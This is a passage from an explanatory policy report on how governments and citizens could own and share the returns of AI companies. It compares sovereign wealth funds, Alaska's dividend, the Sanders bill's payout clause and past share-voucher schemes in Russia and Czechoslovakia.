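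The bank's other arguments are better. If a large company split in two, a limit on holdings in each company would no longer restrain the fund, even though its exposure to AI would be the same. Markets as concentrated as today's have also not consistently performed poorly. In the United States since 1926, shares returned an average of 7.6 percent a year above the risk-free rate in the decade after periods of high concentration, compared with 6.5 percent after periods of low concentration.

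Deputy chief executive Trond Grande said in October that the fund held slightly less than the index weight of some large technology companies but had little room to go further, according to CFi.CN's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元，继续对大型科技股保持谨慎* (2026). The arrangement that keeps politicians away from individual investments also prevents anyone at the fund from selling most of its AI shares, even if they think a crash is coming.

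### Canada and Britain

Canada announced its first federal sovereign wealth fund in April 2026. The government will put C$25 billion, about US$18 billion, into the Canada Strong Fund, which will take commercial stakes in energy, minerals and infrastructure, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026). That is about C$600 per Canadian. Canada runs a budget deficit, so unlike Norway it is in effect borrowing the money. The fund might profit from selling electricity and metals for AI data centres, but it would not own shares in the AI developers. The full C$25 billion would buy about 1.4 percent of OpenAI.

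Britain has given its Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million, part of which it can invest in young British AI companies. The full sum is about £7 per resident and would buy roughly 0.05 percent of OpenAI, but £5 million would buy a tenth of a start-up worth £50 million. The unit's main purpose is to build up a British industry, so judging it only by its returns would be unfair. But a fund with that purpose will tend to hold the companies a government wants to help, while a citizen dividend would depend on holding the most profitable ones.

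*Universal Asset Owners* distinguishes between funds that politicians direct and those that managers run at arm's length from government, as in Norway. Canada has promised that its fund will invest commercially, but the fund will work in sectors where the government also grants permits and sets policy. Its first purchases should show how independent its managers are.

### Who gets the returns

None of the funds that bought shares in the frontier developers pays citizens an equal cash dividend like the one Alaska's oil fund pays its residents.

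| Owner | Who controls it | Where the returns go |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | Parliament and the Finance Ministry set the rules; the central bank invests | The national budget |
| GIC and Temasek | Boards of companies that Singapore's government owns | Partly the national budget, the rest reinvested |
| MGX | Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser | Abu Dhabi's state companies and outside investors |
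| Public Investment Fund and Humain | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both | Reinvestment and national development projects |
| Chinese state investors | Ministries and state-owned companies | The investors themselves, and industrial policy |

Singapore's budget receives up to half of the expected long-term return on the country's reserves, and this money pays for roughly a fifth of government spending. Citizens benefit through public services and lower taxes, and voters can replace the government that spends the money, although the same party has won every election since independence. In Norway, the governing party has changed many times since the country's fund was created.

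No elected body controls MGX or the Saudi fund. If MGX's $20 billion gain were divided equally among the Emirates' roughly one million citizens, each would get about $20,000. But no citizen has a legal claim to it, and part belongs to outside investors in MGX's funds. Emiratis do get free health care and schooling, and often a government job, paid for partly by oil and investment income. Foreigners, who make up nearly 90 percent of the population, get much less.

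A state can own a valuable block of AI shares without spreading ownership. The shares add to the power of whoever already controls the state's money, and in a monarchy this may be one family.

### The price of buying

A state fund that buys at the market price earns an unusually high return only if AI is more profitable than investors expected. Anthropic's early investors have had such a return, but nobody could be sure of it when they bought, and others could not simply have joined them, because Anthropic decided who could invest in its funding rounds. States can sometimes get good terms by offering what private investors can't, such as land, cheap electricity or quick permits. The public then pays part of the price in another form, so a government that sells power to a data centre below cost should subtract the loss from the gain on its shares.

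Shares are more useful as insurance to countries without a leading AI company. If wages fall, the United States can tax more of Anthropic's profits, but Singapore or Norway can tax much less of them. Suppose AI is equally likely to cut a government's tax revenue by $10 billion or to leave it unchanged. If the government pays a fair price for shares that will gain $5 billion in the first case and lose $5 billion in the second, it will be $5 billion short either way and can plan for that. The purchase makes no money on average, but it removes the risk of a $10 billion shortfall.

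Buying shares through a sovereign wealth fund works only if the stake is about the right size. Norway's budget already depends so heavily on world share prices that an AI stock crash is probably the greater danger to it.

### Permission from Washington

Foreign states can buy into American AI companies only if the US government allows it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews deals that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2020 it has also been able to review smaller investments in companies that work with critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in important decisions. The parties must notify CFIUS in some cases, including when a largely state-owned investor takes 25 percent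 or more of the votes in such a company. The president can block a deal or order an investor to sell.

These rules give state funds a strong reason to buy shares without seeking influence over the company. A fund that buys 2 percent of OpenAI with no board seat and no access to its research can usually avoid a long review. In 2025 the Treasury began work on a faster process for investors it already knows and trusts from allied countries, which should help Gulf and Asian funds that limit their ties to China.

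Companies screen investors too. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic reportedly refused to let Saudi Arabia take part, for national security reasons. A company that Mubadala owns bought about $500 million of the shares.

Even after a purchase is approved, a foreign owner depends on the goodwill of the country where the company is based. An expert council warned Norway in January that its fund could face higher taxes, new regulation and, in the most extreme case, confiscation abroad. Norges Bank says it has become more important for other countries to see the fund as a purely financial investor.

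The Sanders bill shows how one country's public stake can come at another's expense. If it had applied to all of Nvidia at mid-year, the new shares would have halved the value of Norway's holding and transferred about $31 billion, or $5,500 per Norwegian, to an American fund.

### People in countries without a fund

Most people live in countries that own little or nothing of the leading AI companies. In principle any government can now buy listed shares, but poor countries have little to invest. If a country with 50 million people and a $100 billion economy spent 1 percent of its annual output on Anthropic shares at the offer price, it would own 0.07 percent of the company, worth $20 per person. A 5 percent payout would give each person $1 a year. If the government had borrowed the $1 billion at 9 percent, the interest would be $90 million a year and the payout only $50 million.

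Such a country could get money sooner by taxing AI services sold to its residents, as many countries already tax other digital services. This needs no capital or permission to invest, but it raises little where people buy few AI services, and the US government has often threatened tariffs in response to digital taxes. People could also benefit from using AI, for example for cheap medical advice or tutoring, without owning shares. Neither the tax nor these services would replace lost wages if AI took over work that the country exports, such as call centre services and software.

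An international fund would address the gap in ownership directly. The Windfall Clause of 2019 proposed payments to people in any country, and a nonprofit called the Windfall Trust wants to build a worldwide safety net in case AI puts large numbers of people out of work. If such a fund received 5 percent of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Alphabet at the valuations given earlier, it would have about $435 billion, and a 5 percent annual payout would provide nearly $22 billion a year. That is less than $3 for each person on Earth. If the fund paid only the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would receive about $27 a year, more than a week's income for them.

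The shares would be hard to get. Congress is unlikely to tax American companies for the benefit of foreigners when it has not agreed to do so for Americans. The closest precedent is the seabed beyond national waters, which a United Nations treaty calls the common heritage of mankind. The treaty, which took effect in 1994, provides for sharing the proceeds of mining, but the United States never joined, and by 2025 no commercial mining had taken place. Nobody owned the seabed when countries agreed to this, whereas AI companies have owners who would have to give something up.

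Companies could give shares to an international fund without waiting for a treaty. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, and neither its foundation nor Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has to spend only on Americans. If either company gave 5 percent of its shares, people in countries without a sovereign wealth fund would benefit more than they would from any shares their own governments could afford to buy.

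## Turning shares into payments to citizens

A fund can own trillions of dollars of shares and have no cash to pay citizens. Alaska and Norway avoided this problem because oil brought their governments cash, which they then invested. A fund that receives AI shares as a gift or a tax has to raise cash from those shares.

### Where the cash comes from

The simplest source of payments is company dividends, but the leading AI companies pay very little. Alphabet paid its first dividend in 2024 and distributed about $10 billion in 2025, or 0.25 percent of its $4 trillion value. If every company in Senator Sanders's proposed $7 trillion fund paid at that rate, the fund would receive $17.5 billion a year, about $51 for each US resident. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet profitable in June (Munis 2026, *Make AI work for ordinary people*), and unprofitable companies rarely pay dividends.

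Some companies also return money by buying back their own shares, but that cash goes only to owners who sell.

A fund invested mainly in fast-growing AI companies therefore has to sell shares or borrow to pay citizens. If it sells 5 percent of its holding every year, it keeps about 60 percent of its original shares after ten years and 36 percent after twenty. The fund holds its value if the share price rises by about 5.3 percent a year.

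Borrowing lets the fund keep its shares. Suppose it has $100 billion of shares that pay no dividends, and it gives citizens $5 billion at the end of each year for ten years. It can sell shares to raise the money, or it can borrow at 5 percent and let the interest build up.

| Share price | Left after ten years if the fund sold shares | Left after ten years if it borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 8 percent a year | $143 billion | $153 billion |
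| Stays flat | $50 billion | $37 billion |
| Stays flat, then halves after the last payment | $25 billion | −$13 billion |

Borrowing leaves the fund better off only if the shares grow faster than the debt. In the last row, citizens have received the same $50 billion, but the fund owes more than its shares are worth. Lenders might charge more than 5 percent because of this risk. The federal government can borrow at a lower rate in its own name, but it could do that without a fund, and the payments would then be ordinary deficit spending.

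### What a fund can afford to pay

A payout rule sets how much of a fund the government may spend each year. For the fund to last indefinitely, the government can spend only its real return, which is what the fund earns after inflation. If a fund earns 3 percent a year after inflation and pays out 3 percent, its purchasing power stays almost constant. If it pays out 5 percent, it loses nearly half of that purchasing power in 30 years.

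In 2001, Norway adopted a rule limiting transfers from its oil fund to 4 percent of the fund's value, and it lowered the limit to 3 percent in 2017. According to the IMF, the transfers cover the government's budget deficit excluding oil income, and 3 percent is the fund's expected long-term real return. The rule is a guideline for the average over time, so the government can spend more in a recession and less in a boom.

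Norway has recently stayed below the limit. It spent 2.6 percent of the fund in 2025 and expected to spend 2.7 percent in 2026, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget*. For 2027 the government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner, again 2.7 percent, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A budget deal on 25 November added 7.4 billion kroner, bringing the total to about 110,000 kroner (more than $11,000) per Norwegian.

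Citizens receive these benefits through public spending rather than direct payments. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) lists the measures in the parties' November deal, including more money for hospitals, cheaper kindergartens and a monthly public transport pass for 499 kroner. Norwegians with young children and long bus rides benefit more from such a budget than those with neither.

### How Alaska sets its dividend

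Alaska's Permanent Fund has collected part of the state's oil revenue since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Residents have to apply each year, and children qualify too.

A formula in state law originally set the amount. Officials added up the fund's realised income over the past five years, took 21 percent of the total, and divided half of that among everyone who qualified. If the fund had earned $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion, and 21 percent of it would be $4.2 billion. Half of that, divided among 600,000 people, would be $3,500 each.

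Realised income means interest, rent, company dividends and profits on investments the fund has sold. A rise in the price of shares it still owns doesn't count. A fund that held AI shares and never sold them would therefore pay almost nothing under Alaska's formula, even if their price rose tenfold.

The formula stopped determining the payment in 2016, when the state faced a severe budget shortfall, according to the Juneau Independent. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money, so each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator sued, and in 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the money for dividends every year, regardless of the formula. The formula is still in the law, but legislators have settled the amount in budget negotiations ever since.

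In 2018 Alaska's legislators began using the Permanent Fund's earnings to pay for state government as well as dividends, and they tried to limit the total withdrawn, according to Fortune (2022). The limit is now 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years, but it does not set how much of the withdrawal goes to residents. Some legislators want to return to the old dividend formula, and others prefer to split the money equally between dividends and services, according to the Juneau Empire.

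| Year | Payment per person | How the amount came about |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | Half of the permitted withdrawal, plus an energy payment |
| 2023 | $1,312 | Budget negotiations |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Budget negotiations, plus an energy rebate from surplus oil revenue |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Budget negotiations |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $1,000 dividend, plus $200 for energy |

Alaska's $1,000 dividend in 2025 was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation, and it did not rise in 2026, according to the Juneau Independent. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which would be more than $3,000 in today's money.

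Since 2020, Alaska's legislators have approved larger Permanent Fund dividends in election years than in other years (Juneau Empire, *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). Oil revenue explains at least part of the pattern. Oil prices were high in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine and in 2026 because of the war in Iran, and surplus oil money also raised the 2024 dividend.

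The Alaska Permanent Fund has earned $114.5 billion since 1977 and distributed $51.4 billion of that, according to *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2026). By July it was worth $91 billion, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). That is about $150,000 for each of the nearly 600,000 people who receive the dividend. Paying out 5 percent of the fund a year would give each of them about $7,600.

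Alaskans receive much less because the fund pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations in an ordinary year. The 2025 dividend cost $685 million, less than a fifth of what the state could withdraw. Alaska also has no state income tax, so residents get much of the fund's income as services and lower taxes.

Cutting dividends to fund services takes a larger share of income from poorer families. When Alaska cuts its Permanent Fund dividend by $1,000 per person, a family of four loses $4,000, whether it earns $40,000 a year or $400,000. *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* (Keithley, 2026) argues on these grounds that the cuts fall hardest on middle- and lower-income families. A state income tax could raise the same money and take more of it from the rich.

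### The payout clause in the Sanders bill

Sanders's office has promised payments of about $1,000 a year, but the bill does not guarantee them. Under the U.S. Senate text, 5 percent of the fund's average value, minus the cost of running the fund, is "authorized to be appropriated" each year. An authorization only permits Congress to provide money later, so Congress would still have to pass an appropriation every year, and it could choose a smaller amount or nothing. Alaska's legislature has the same power over the state's dividend.

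The clause also lets Congress choose how to spend the money. It mentions direct payments to the American people, along with health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. If Congress gave residents the same fraction as Alaska did in 2025, a payment of $1,020 would shrink to less than $200. The bill also doesn't require equal payments.

The drafters could fix this by writing a permanent appropriation for equal payments into the bill. The Treasury would then make the payments each year without a new vote, as it does with Social Security pensions. A later Congress could still repeal the law, but it could no longer stop the payments by doing nothing, as it could under the current text.

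Changing the appropriation would not put cash in the fund. The bill says no payout may "require the sale or other disposition" of the fund's shares, and it gives the fund no power to borrow. The fund's only source of cash would then be company dividends, unless the commission that manages it voluntarily sells shares, which the bill doesn't expressly forbid.

The bill's 5 percent is a fraction of the fund's market value, and the bill does not require companies to pay dividends. Munis nonetheless describes the $1,000 payments as coming from an "expected 5% dividend from the AI companies". Sanders replied, "We will see what happens," when reporters asked him what would happen if the companies continued to make no profit.

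The fund would hold half the shares in each company, so it could use its votes to press for dividends. It would need $350 billion a year, or 5 percent of $7 trillion. Because private shareholders would receive the same amount per share, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. The Congressional Research Service puts all AI-related investment in the United States in 2026 at close to $600 billion. Dividends that large would probably force the companies to cut their spending on data centres sharply or borrow heavily. Half the money would also go to private owners, most of them wealthy.

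The clause would cause trouble even in a good year, because the 5 percent applies to the average of the fund's month-end values during the same fiscal year. Nobody could calculate the amount until the year was over, so Congress would have to rely on an estimate or pay the money afterwards.

The other problem is how to value unlisted companies. The Treasury could use the price in the most recent private deal, but then investors who bought a tiny part of OpenAI could change the payout for the whole country. If a new deal valued OpenAI 10 percent above its current $1.25 trillion, the fund's half would gain $62.5 billion on paper and the authorized payout would rise by $3.1 billion, but the fund would have no more cash.

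### How much each person would get

The table shows what each of 342 million US residents would receive if a fund could raise enough cash to pay out 5 percent of its value each year. The money is divided equally, with no deduction for running costs. The last column shows the payment if the companies became ten times as valuable and the fund kept all its shares without dilution.

| What the fund owns | Value today | Yearly payment per person | Payment after tenfold growth |
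|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI, at its mid-2026 value of $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $6 | $62 |
| Half of OpenAI, at $1.25 trillion | $625 billion | $91 | $914 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Alphabet | $435 billion | $64 | $636 |
| Half of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $1,023 | $10,234 |

A 5 percent stake in one company would be too small to matter to most households, even after tenfold growth. Axios suggests that small stakes could still be meaningful to the federal government, using the example of a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. That stake would pay each citizen about $9 a year.

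The Sanders fund would roughly triple the property income of middle-income American households, if they did not lose much on AI shares they already owned. Households in the middle fifth by income received about $1,300 in interest, dividends, rent and similar income in 2024, while those in the top fifth received about $10,200, according to figures that Keithley cites. An average household of 2.5 people would get about $2,560 from the fund.

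The payment would not replace a wage, because $1,023 a year is less than $20 a week. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost $4.1 trillion a year. To pay that much, the fund would have to be worth about $82 trillion at a 5 percent payout rate, or about $137 trillion at Norway's 3 percent. By comparison, all the shares and mutual funds that American households now own are worth roughly $65 trillion, an estimate based on Federal Reserve figures for the richest 1 percent.

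Norway spends almost $12,000 per person from its fund, but the fund holds about $410,000 for each citizen. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,500 for each US resident.

Tenfold growth would bring the Sanders payment close to $12,000, but the companies would then be worth $140 trillion. All the world's listed companies are worth roughly $110 trillion today, an estimate based on the size of Norway's shareholdings and its average stake of 1.5 percent in each company. A single company like OpenAI could grow tenfold by taking business from others, but the whole group could do so only if AI made the world economy much larger or took a far greater share of its profits. The calculation is still useful because people would most need the payments under those conditions, but it applies to an economy very different from today's.

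The fund would also have to keep its shares until then. At 10 percent growth a year, a company takes about 24 years to become ten times as valuable. A fund that sold 5 percent of its shares every year to pay citizens would have only 29 percent of them left by then, so its value would have risen less than threefold. The Sanders payment would be about $3,000 instead of $10,234. If the companies became profitable enough to pay large dividends, the fund could sell fewer shares. But workers might lose their jobs years before that happened, and the early payments would have to come mostly from selling shares or borrowing.

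### Selling without pushing down the price

If the commission paid the full 5 percent by selling shares, it would sell $350 billion worth in the first year, almost four times what Anthropic and its shareholders raised in November's offering. Over about 250 trading days, that comes to $1.4 billion a day. Investors trade far more than that in Nvidia and Alphabet on an ordinary day, so small, regular sales of those shares would probably have a modest effect on their prices.

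Selling half of OpenAI would be much harder, because the company isn't listed and recently had trouble finding enough buyers for less than 1 percent of its shares. The fund could sell more of its shares in listed companies instead, but it would then depend increasingly on shares it couldn't sell.

If investors expected steady government selling and paid 2 percent less for the shares, the fund's $7 trillion holding would lose $140 billion in value, equal to 40 percent of a year's payments. Publishing a schedule of sales would help, because buyers would know that the government was selling to pay citizens and not because it had learned something bad about the companies.

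A fund that had to sell quickly would have no such protection. Norges Bank warns that Norway's fund is so large that it has very limited scope to sell quickly in a crisis. Sanders's fund would own a far larger share of each company than Norway's does.

### When prices fall

In Norway's stress test, shares lose 53 percent after AI fails to raise productivity. The same fall would cut the Sanders fund's payment from $1,023 to about $480. The Sanders fund could easily lose more, because it would own shares only in companies in the AI business, while Norway owns shares in thousands of companies. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, fell 78 percent between 2000 and 2002 and took until 2015 to recover. A fall of that size would cut the payment to about $225.

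A payout rule can make payments fall more gradually after a loss by using the fund's average value over several years. Suppose the Sanders fund has been worth $7 trillion for a long time and then loses half its value at the start of a year. The table ignores payouts from the fund in the meantime.

| Year after the fall | Payment under the bill's one-year average | Payment under a five-year average |
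|---|---|---|
| 1 | $512 | $921 |
| 2 | $512 | $819 |
| 3 | $512 | $716 |
| 4 | $512 | $614 |
| 5 | $512 | $512 |

The five-year average would give households time to adjust, but it would shrink the fund further. In the first year the fund would spend $315 billion, or 9 percent of the remaining $3.5 trillion, and it would have to sell many shares at the low price to do so. The loss would be small if prices recovered quickly, but if they stayed low, later payments would be smaller than the table shows.

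Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's fund, warns in Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* that tax revenue and transfers from the fund could fall together in a decade-long slump, while the cost of unemployment benefits rose. The government would then be tempted to spend more than the spending rule allows, just when selling shares would do the most harm.

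Citizens who depended on the payment would have the same problem. If an AI crash caused a recession, some people would lose their jobs in the same year that their payment halved. AI shares insure households against losing work to successful AI, but add to their losses if AI fails and damages the wider economy.

### Should the fund own only AI companies?

The fund can protect itself against a crash by owning many kinds of companies, but each AI share it exchanges for part of a supermarket or a railway weakens the insurance it provides against lost wages.

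Whether a fund should own only AI developers or other companies too depends on which companies end up with the profits. The next table compares a fund that owns only AI developers with one that holds 40 percent in developers and 60 percent in other companies. Each starts with $20,000 per person and pays out 5 percent, so the first payment is $1,000. The changes in share prices are invented for illustration.

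| What happens | Developers' shares | Other shares | Payment, developers only | Payment, mixed fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces many workers and developers keep the profits | 5 times as valuable | 1.5 times | $5,000 | $2,900 |
| AI replaces many workers, but competition passes the profits to companies that use it | Unchanged | 3 times | $1,000 | $2,200 |
| AI disappoints | Lose 70 percent | Lose 20 percent | $300 | $600 |

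The fund that owns only developers pays the most by a wide margin in the first row. In the second row, workers lose just as much, but that fund gives them no extra help. Someone who wants insurance against lost wages should care about both outcomes, and nobody knows which is more likely. The mixed fund pays more than twice its starting amount in either case, so it looks like the better choice unless there is strong reason to think that developers will keep the profits.

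Owning shares in more AI companies diversifies a fund less than it seems to. Norges Bank points out that many of the largest companies in its index depend on the same things, including returns on AI infrastructure, American technology regulation and access to advanced chips. A fund with shares in OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Alphabet is protected if one developer beats another, but it could lose on all four if demand for AI were lower than expected.

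A fund that bought the whole American stock market would own a lot of AI, because a few large technology companies make up so much of the S&P 500. It would gain considerably if AI companies prospered, and in a crash it would lose less than a fund that held only AI companies.

Norges Bank mentions that the American market's concentration in a few companies previously peaked in the late 1960s and around 2000, and that about a decade of weak returns followed each peak. Two episodes are too few to predict a third, and concentrated markets have not consistently performed badly, but a fund might have to wait a long time for prices to recover.

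A fund that starts with AI shares can diversify only by selling some of them. To move half of a $7 trillion fund into other investments over ten years, the commission would have to sell $350 billion of shares a year at today's prices, on top of whatever it sold to pay citizens. It would also lose the votes that come with those shares, which some supporters of the bill value more than the money.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund aims to keep about 70 percent of its money in shares, so it sells some after large price rises and buys after large falls. A similar rule for an AI fund could cap the percentage held in AI companies and require the managers to sell any excess gradually. The fund would then collect part of the gains in a boom and have bonds or other shares to draw on in a crash. If the boom never ended, it would earn less than a fund that held only AI shares.

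### What payments have done in Alaska

Critics often worry that cash payments will lead people to stop working. Alaska is the best place to test this for a permanent, near-universal payment because the state pays almost all residents a dividend. But that also means researchers can't compare recipients with similar Alaskans who don't get it.

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu solved this problem in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022) by constructing an artificial comparison state. They weighted data from other American states so that the average resembled Alaska before the first dividend in 1982, then compared Alaska's employment with that average over the following decades.

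The study found that the dividend had no effect on the percentage of people with a job. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, about 17 percent above its usual level. The dividend may have led some people to work fewer hours, or drawn people into part-time jobs who would otherwise not have worked.

Jones and Marinescu suggest that two effects may have cancelled each other out. Some people probably worked less because they had more money, but residents also spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. An experiment that pays a few thousand people would not create this second effect, so Alaska's experience is especially relevant to a national dividend.

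The study is limited because Alaska's economy depends so heavily on oil that no mixture of other states can reproduce it exactly, and because there were only a few years of data from before 1982. The result is good evidence that a payment of $1,000 or $2,000 a year doesn't cause people to leave work in large numbers, but it can't show what people would do with $12,000 a year, which some could live on if they shared a home.

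Evidence on poverty is more encouraging. In *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016), Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage used census surveys to estimate how many families would be poor with and without the dividend. They first corrected the data because many families hadn't reported all of their dividend income. They estimated that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans, or about 2 to 3 percent of the population, above the official poverty line.

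This calculation subtracts the dividend from a family's income and assumes that the rest of their income would have been the same without it. If people would have earned more without the dividend, the calculation overstates the benefit, but the employment findings suggest that this error is not large.

A related 2016 university study by Gunnar Knapp, Berman and Mouhcine Guettabi estimated that cutting the dividend by $1,000 per person to balance the state budget would push another 12,000 to 15,000 Alaskans below the poverty line. The governor's veto that year cut the dividend by almost exactly $1,000 per person.

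A payment of $1,023 per person would have a similar effect on families near the poverty line elsewhere in the United States. A family of four would receive about $4,090, roughly an eighth of the official poverty line for its size. Many families just below the line would rise above it, but a family that had lost its only wage would still be poor.

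## One common fund or shares in each citizen's name

Alaska's oil fund pays residents a dividend that legislators can cut, but residents don't own shares of the fund that they could sell or leave to their children. A government that obtained AI shares could instead put them in each citizen's name. If it held 5 percent of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Alphabet, it could give every US resident shares worth about $1,270, or keep the shares in a common fund and pay everyone about $64 a year. The two options are worth the same on paper, but people who own their shares may sell them.

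### Three ways to hold the same shares

A third design gives each citizen a personal share that pays income but can't be sold for cash.

| | Common fund | Individual account | Unsellable personal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Alaska's oil fund | Trump Accounts for children | John Roemer's coupon scheme |
| Who votes | Managers or officials the state appoints | The owner, or a fund manager if the account holds index funds | Managers of the mutual funds that citizens choose |
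| Who can sell | The fund | The owner, usually from adulthood | Nobody for cash, though holders can switch investments |
| Children and newcomers | Payments start as soon as they qualify | Nothing, unless someone pays for new accounts | An equal allotment at adulthood, recycled from people who have died |
| What a later government can take back | Payments, and the fund itself | New deposits easily, existing shares with difficulty | Income and new allotments, by changing the law |

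Private accounts are harder to seize than a common fund, but governments have done it. In 2010 Hungary told workers with private pension savings that they would lose future state pension rights unless they moved the money to the state. All but about 100,000 of some 3 million savers moved their money.

Ending new deposits is much easier. Britain used to give each newborn at least £250 in an investment account called a Child Trust Fund. A new government cut the payments in 2010 and closed the scheme to children born from January 2011. Children who already had accounts kept them.

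### How Russians lost their vouchers

Russia tried individual ownership on the largest scale. From October 1992 the government offered every citizen, including children, a voucher for shares in state companies. About 144 million people collected one. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, said a voucher would eventually be worth two Volga cars.

Russians could exchange their privatisation vouchers for shares at an auction, hand them to an investment fund, or sell them for cash. Many sold at once, because prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 and families needed money. A voucher sold for as little as about $4 in 1993 and for about $20 near the end of the programme in mid-1994. Even at $20, all the vouchers together were worth less than $3 billion. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who helped design the programme, calculated in *Privatizing Russia* that the whole of Russian industry was worth under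 $12 billion at the auction prices, less than the value of one large American food company.

Ordinary citizens were also bidding for the shares that insiders had left. Roughly three-quarters of companies chose an option that let managers and workers buy 51 percent of the voting shares at a price based on old book values, which inflation had made trivial. Managers then bought shares from their workers, some of whom feared losing their jobs if they refused. Many companies kept their own lists of shareholders, so a manager could decline to record an outsider's purchase.

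About 600 investment funds gathered some 45 million vouchers. Many of these funds later collapsed or disappeared, and their investors got little or nothing.

Blasi, Kroumova and Kruse report in *Kremlin Capitalism* (1997) that managers and workers together held about 65 percent of the average privatised Russian company in 1994 and 58 percent in 1996, while outside investors' holdings grew from 21 to 32 percent. Workers often owned more shares than managers but seldom used them to oppose managers, who could dismiss them. By 2003, according to Guriev and Rachinsky's *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005), 22 business groups controlled about 40 percent of Russian industry.

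The largest fortunes did not come mainly from vouchers. In 1995 the government pledged stakes in oil and metal companies to a few banks as collateral for loans it never repaid, and the banks acquired the stakes cheaply. Some of the concentration would therefore have happened even if no citizen had sold a voucher.

### Czechoslovakia's funds

Czechoslovakia didn't let people sell their vouchers. In the first round of its programme, in 1992, about 8.5 million adults each paid 1,000 crowns, roughly a week's wages, for a booklet of 1,000 points. They used the points to bid for shares in nearly 1,500 companies. If people wanted more of a company's shares than the state was offering, officials raised the price in points and ran the bidding again. The average participant received shares with a book value of about 35,000 crowns, though many soon traded for much less.

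Few people knew which companies to choose, so investment funds offered to do it for them. The best-known fund manager, Viktor Kožený, promised investors more than ten times the price of their booklet after a year and a day. Funds received about 72 percent of the points in the first round and 64 percent in the second, which the Czech Republic held after the country split. Some of the biggest funds belonged to banks in which the state still had large stakes, so the state kept indirect influence over companies it had just privatized.

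The fund managers controlled far more wealth than they owned, and some stole it. A manager might have a company sell its best machines cheaply to a business the manager secretly owned. Czechs called this "tunnelling", a word economists have since adopted. Kožený left for the Bahamas, and in 2010 a Prague court sentenced him in his absence to ten years in prison for embezzling from his funds.

But spreading shares thinly has a drawback too, because a person with a tiny stake has little reason to watch the managers. Claessens and Djankov (1999) studied 706 Czech companies from 1992 to 1997 and found that those with more concentrated ownership were more profitable and more productive. Better companies may have attracted large buyers in the first place, so concentration may not explain the whole difference.

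The Czech case shows that barring people from selling vouchers doesn't protect them if someone else controls the shares without oversight. American investors in listed AI companies have better protection than Russians or Czechs did. Anthropic and SpaceX publish audited accounts, their shares have a market price, and an independent record shows who owns them. An American who sold a $1,270 stake would probably get $1,270. The remaining danger is that people in debt would sell early, spend the money, and own nothing if AI later took their jobs.

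### Roemer's coupons

The economist John Roemer proposed a way to prevent such sales in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). On reaching adulthood, each citizen would receive the same number of coupons, a separate currency that could buy only shares in mutual funds. The funds would use the coupons to buy shares in companies. Citizens could switch funds at prices set in coupons and would receive dividends in ordinary money. When they died, their holdings would return to the treasury, which would issue coupons to the next generation.

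A billionaire could not buy other citizens' shares, because dollars would not buy shares. Some citizens would choose better funds and end up with more coupons than others, but nobody could start with more or inherit any. Roemer also wanted profits spread widely for a political reason. For instance, a small group that gets most of the profit from pollution has a strong reason to lobby to allow pollution, while people who each receive a small part would suffer more from the dirty air than they gained.

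Citizens would buy shares with coupons, which cannot pay for a data centre. Companies would instead raise cash by borrowing from banks or by exchanging coupons for investment money at the treasury. The banks would also supervise managers, as large Japanese banks then did. Shleifer and Vishny object in *The Politics of Market Socialism* (1994) that politicians would still control the companies and use them for political ends, such as keeping unneeded workers. This objection is especially strong for AI developers, which would need hundreds of billions of dollars from lenders under government influence.

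People would also look for ways around the ban. Someone who expected $500 a year in dividends could sign them over to a lender for $3,000 today. Altman anticipated this problem in his 2021 plan for an annual share tax and proposed that the government make such contracts unenforceable. Older citizens, whose coupons would vanish when they died, could also choose funds that made companies sell their assets and pay out the proceeds as dividends. Regulators would have to stop this to keep companies from shrinking.

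The ban on selling also hurts the people it is meant to protect. A family facing eviction might be much better off with $1,270 now than with $64 a year, and forbidding the sale means treating the family as unable to judge that for itself.

No country has adopted Roemer's scheme, but Alaska has a smaller example of shares that people can't sell. In 1971 Congress settled Native land claims by giving about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations. About 80,000 Alaska Natives became shareholders, typically with 100 shares each. The ban on selling was due to end in 1991, but Congress kept it in place unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. More than 50 years later, the regional corporations still belong to Native shareholders.

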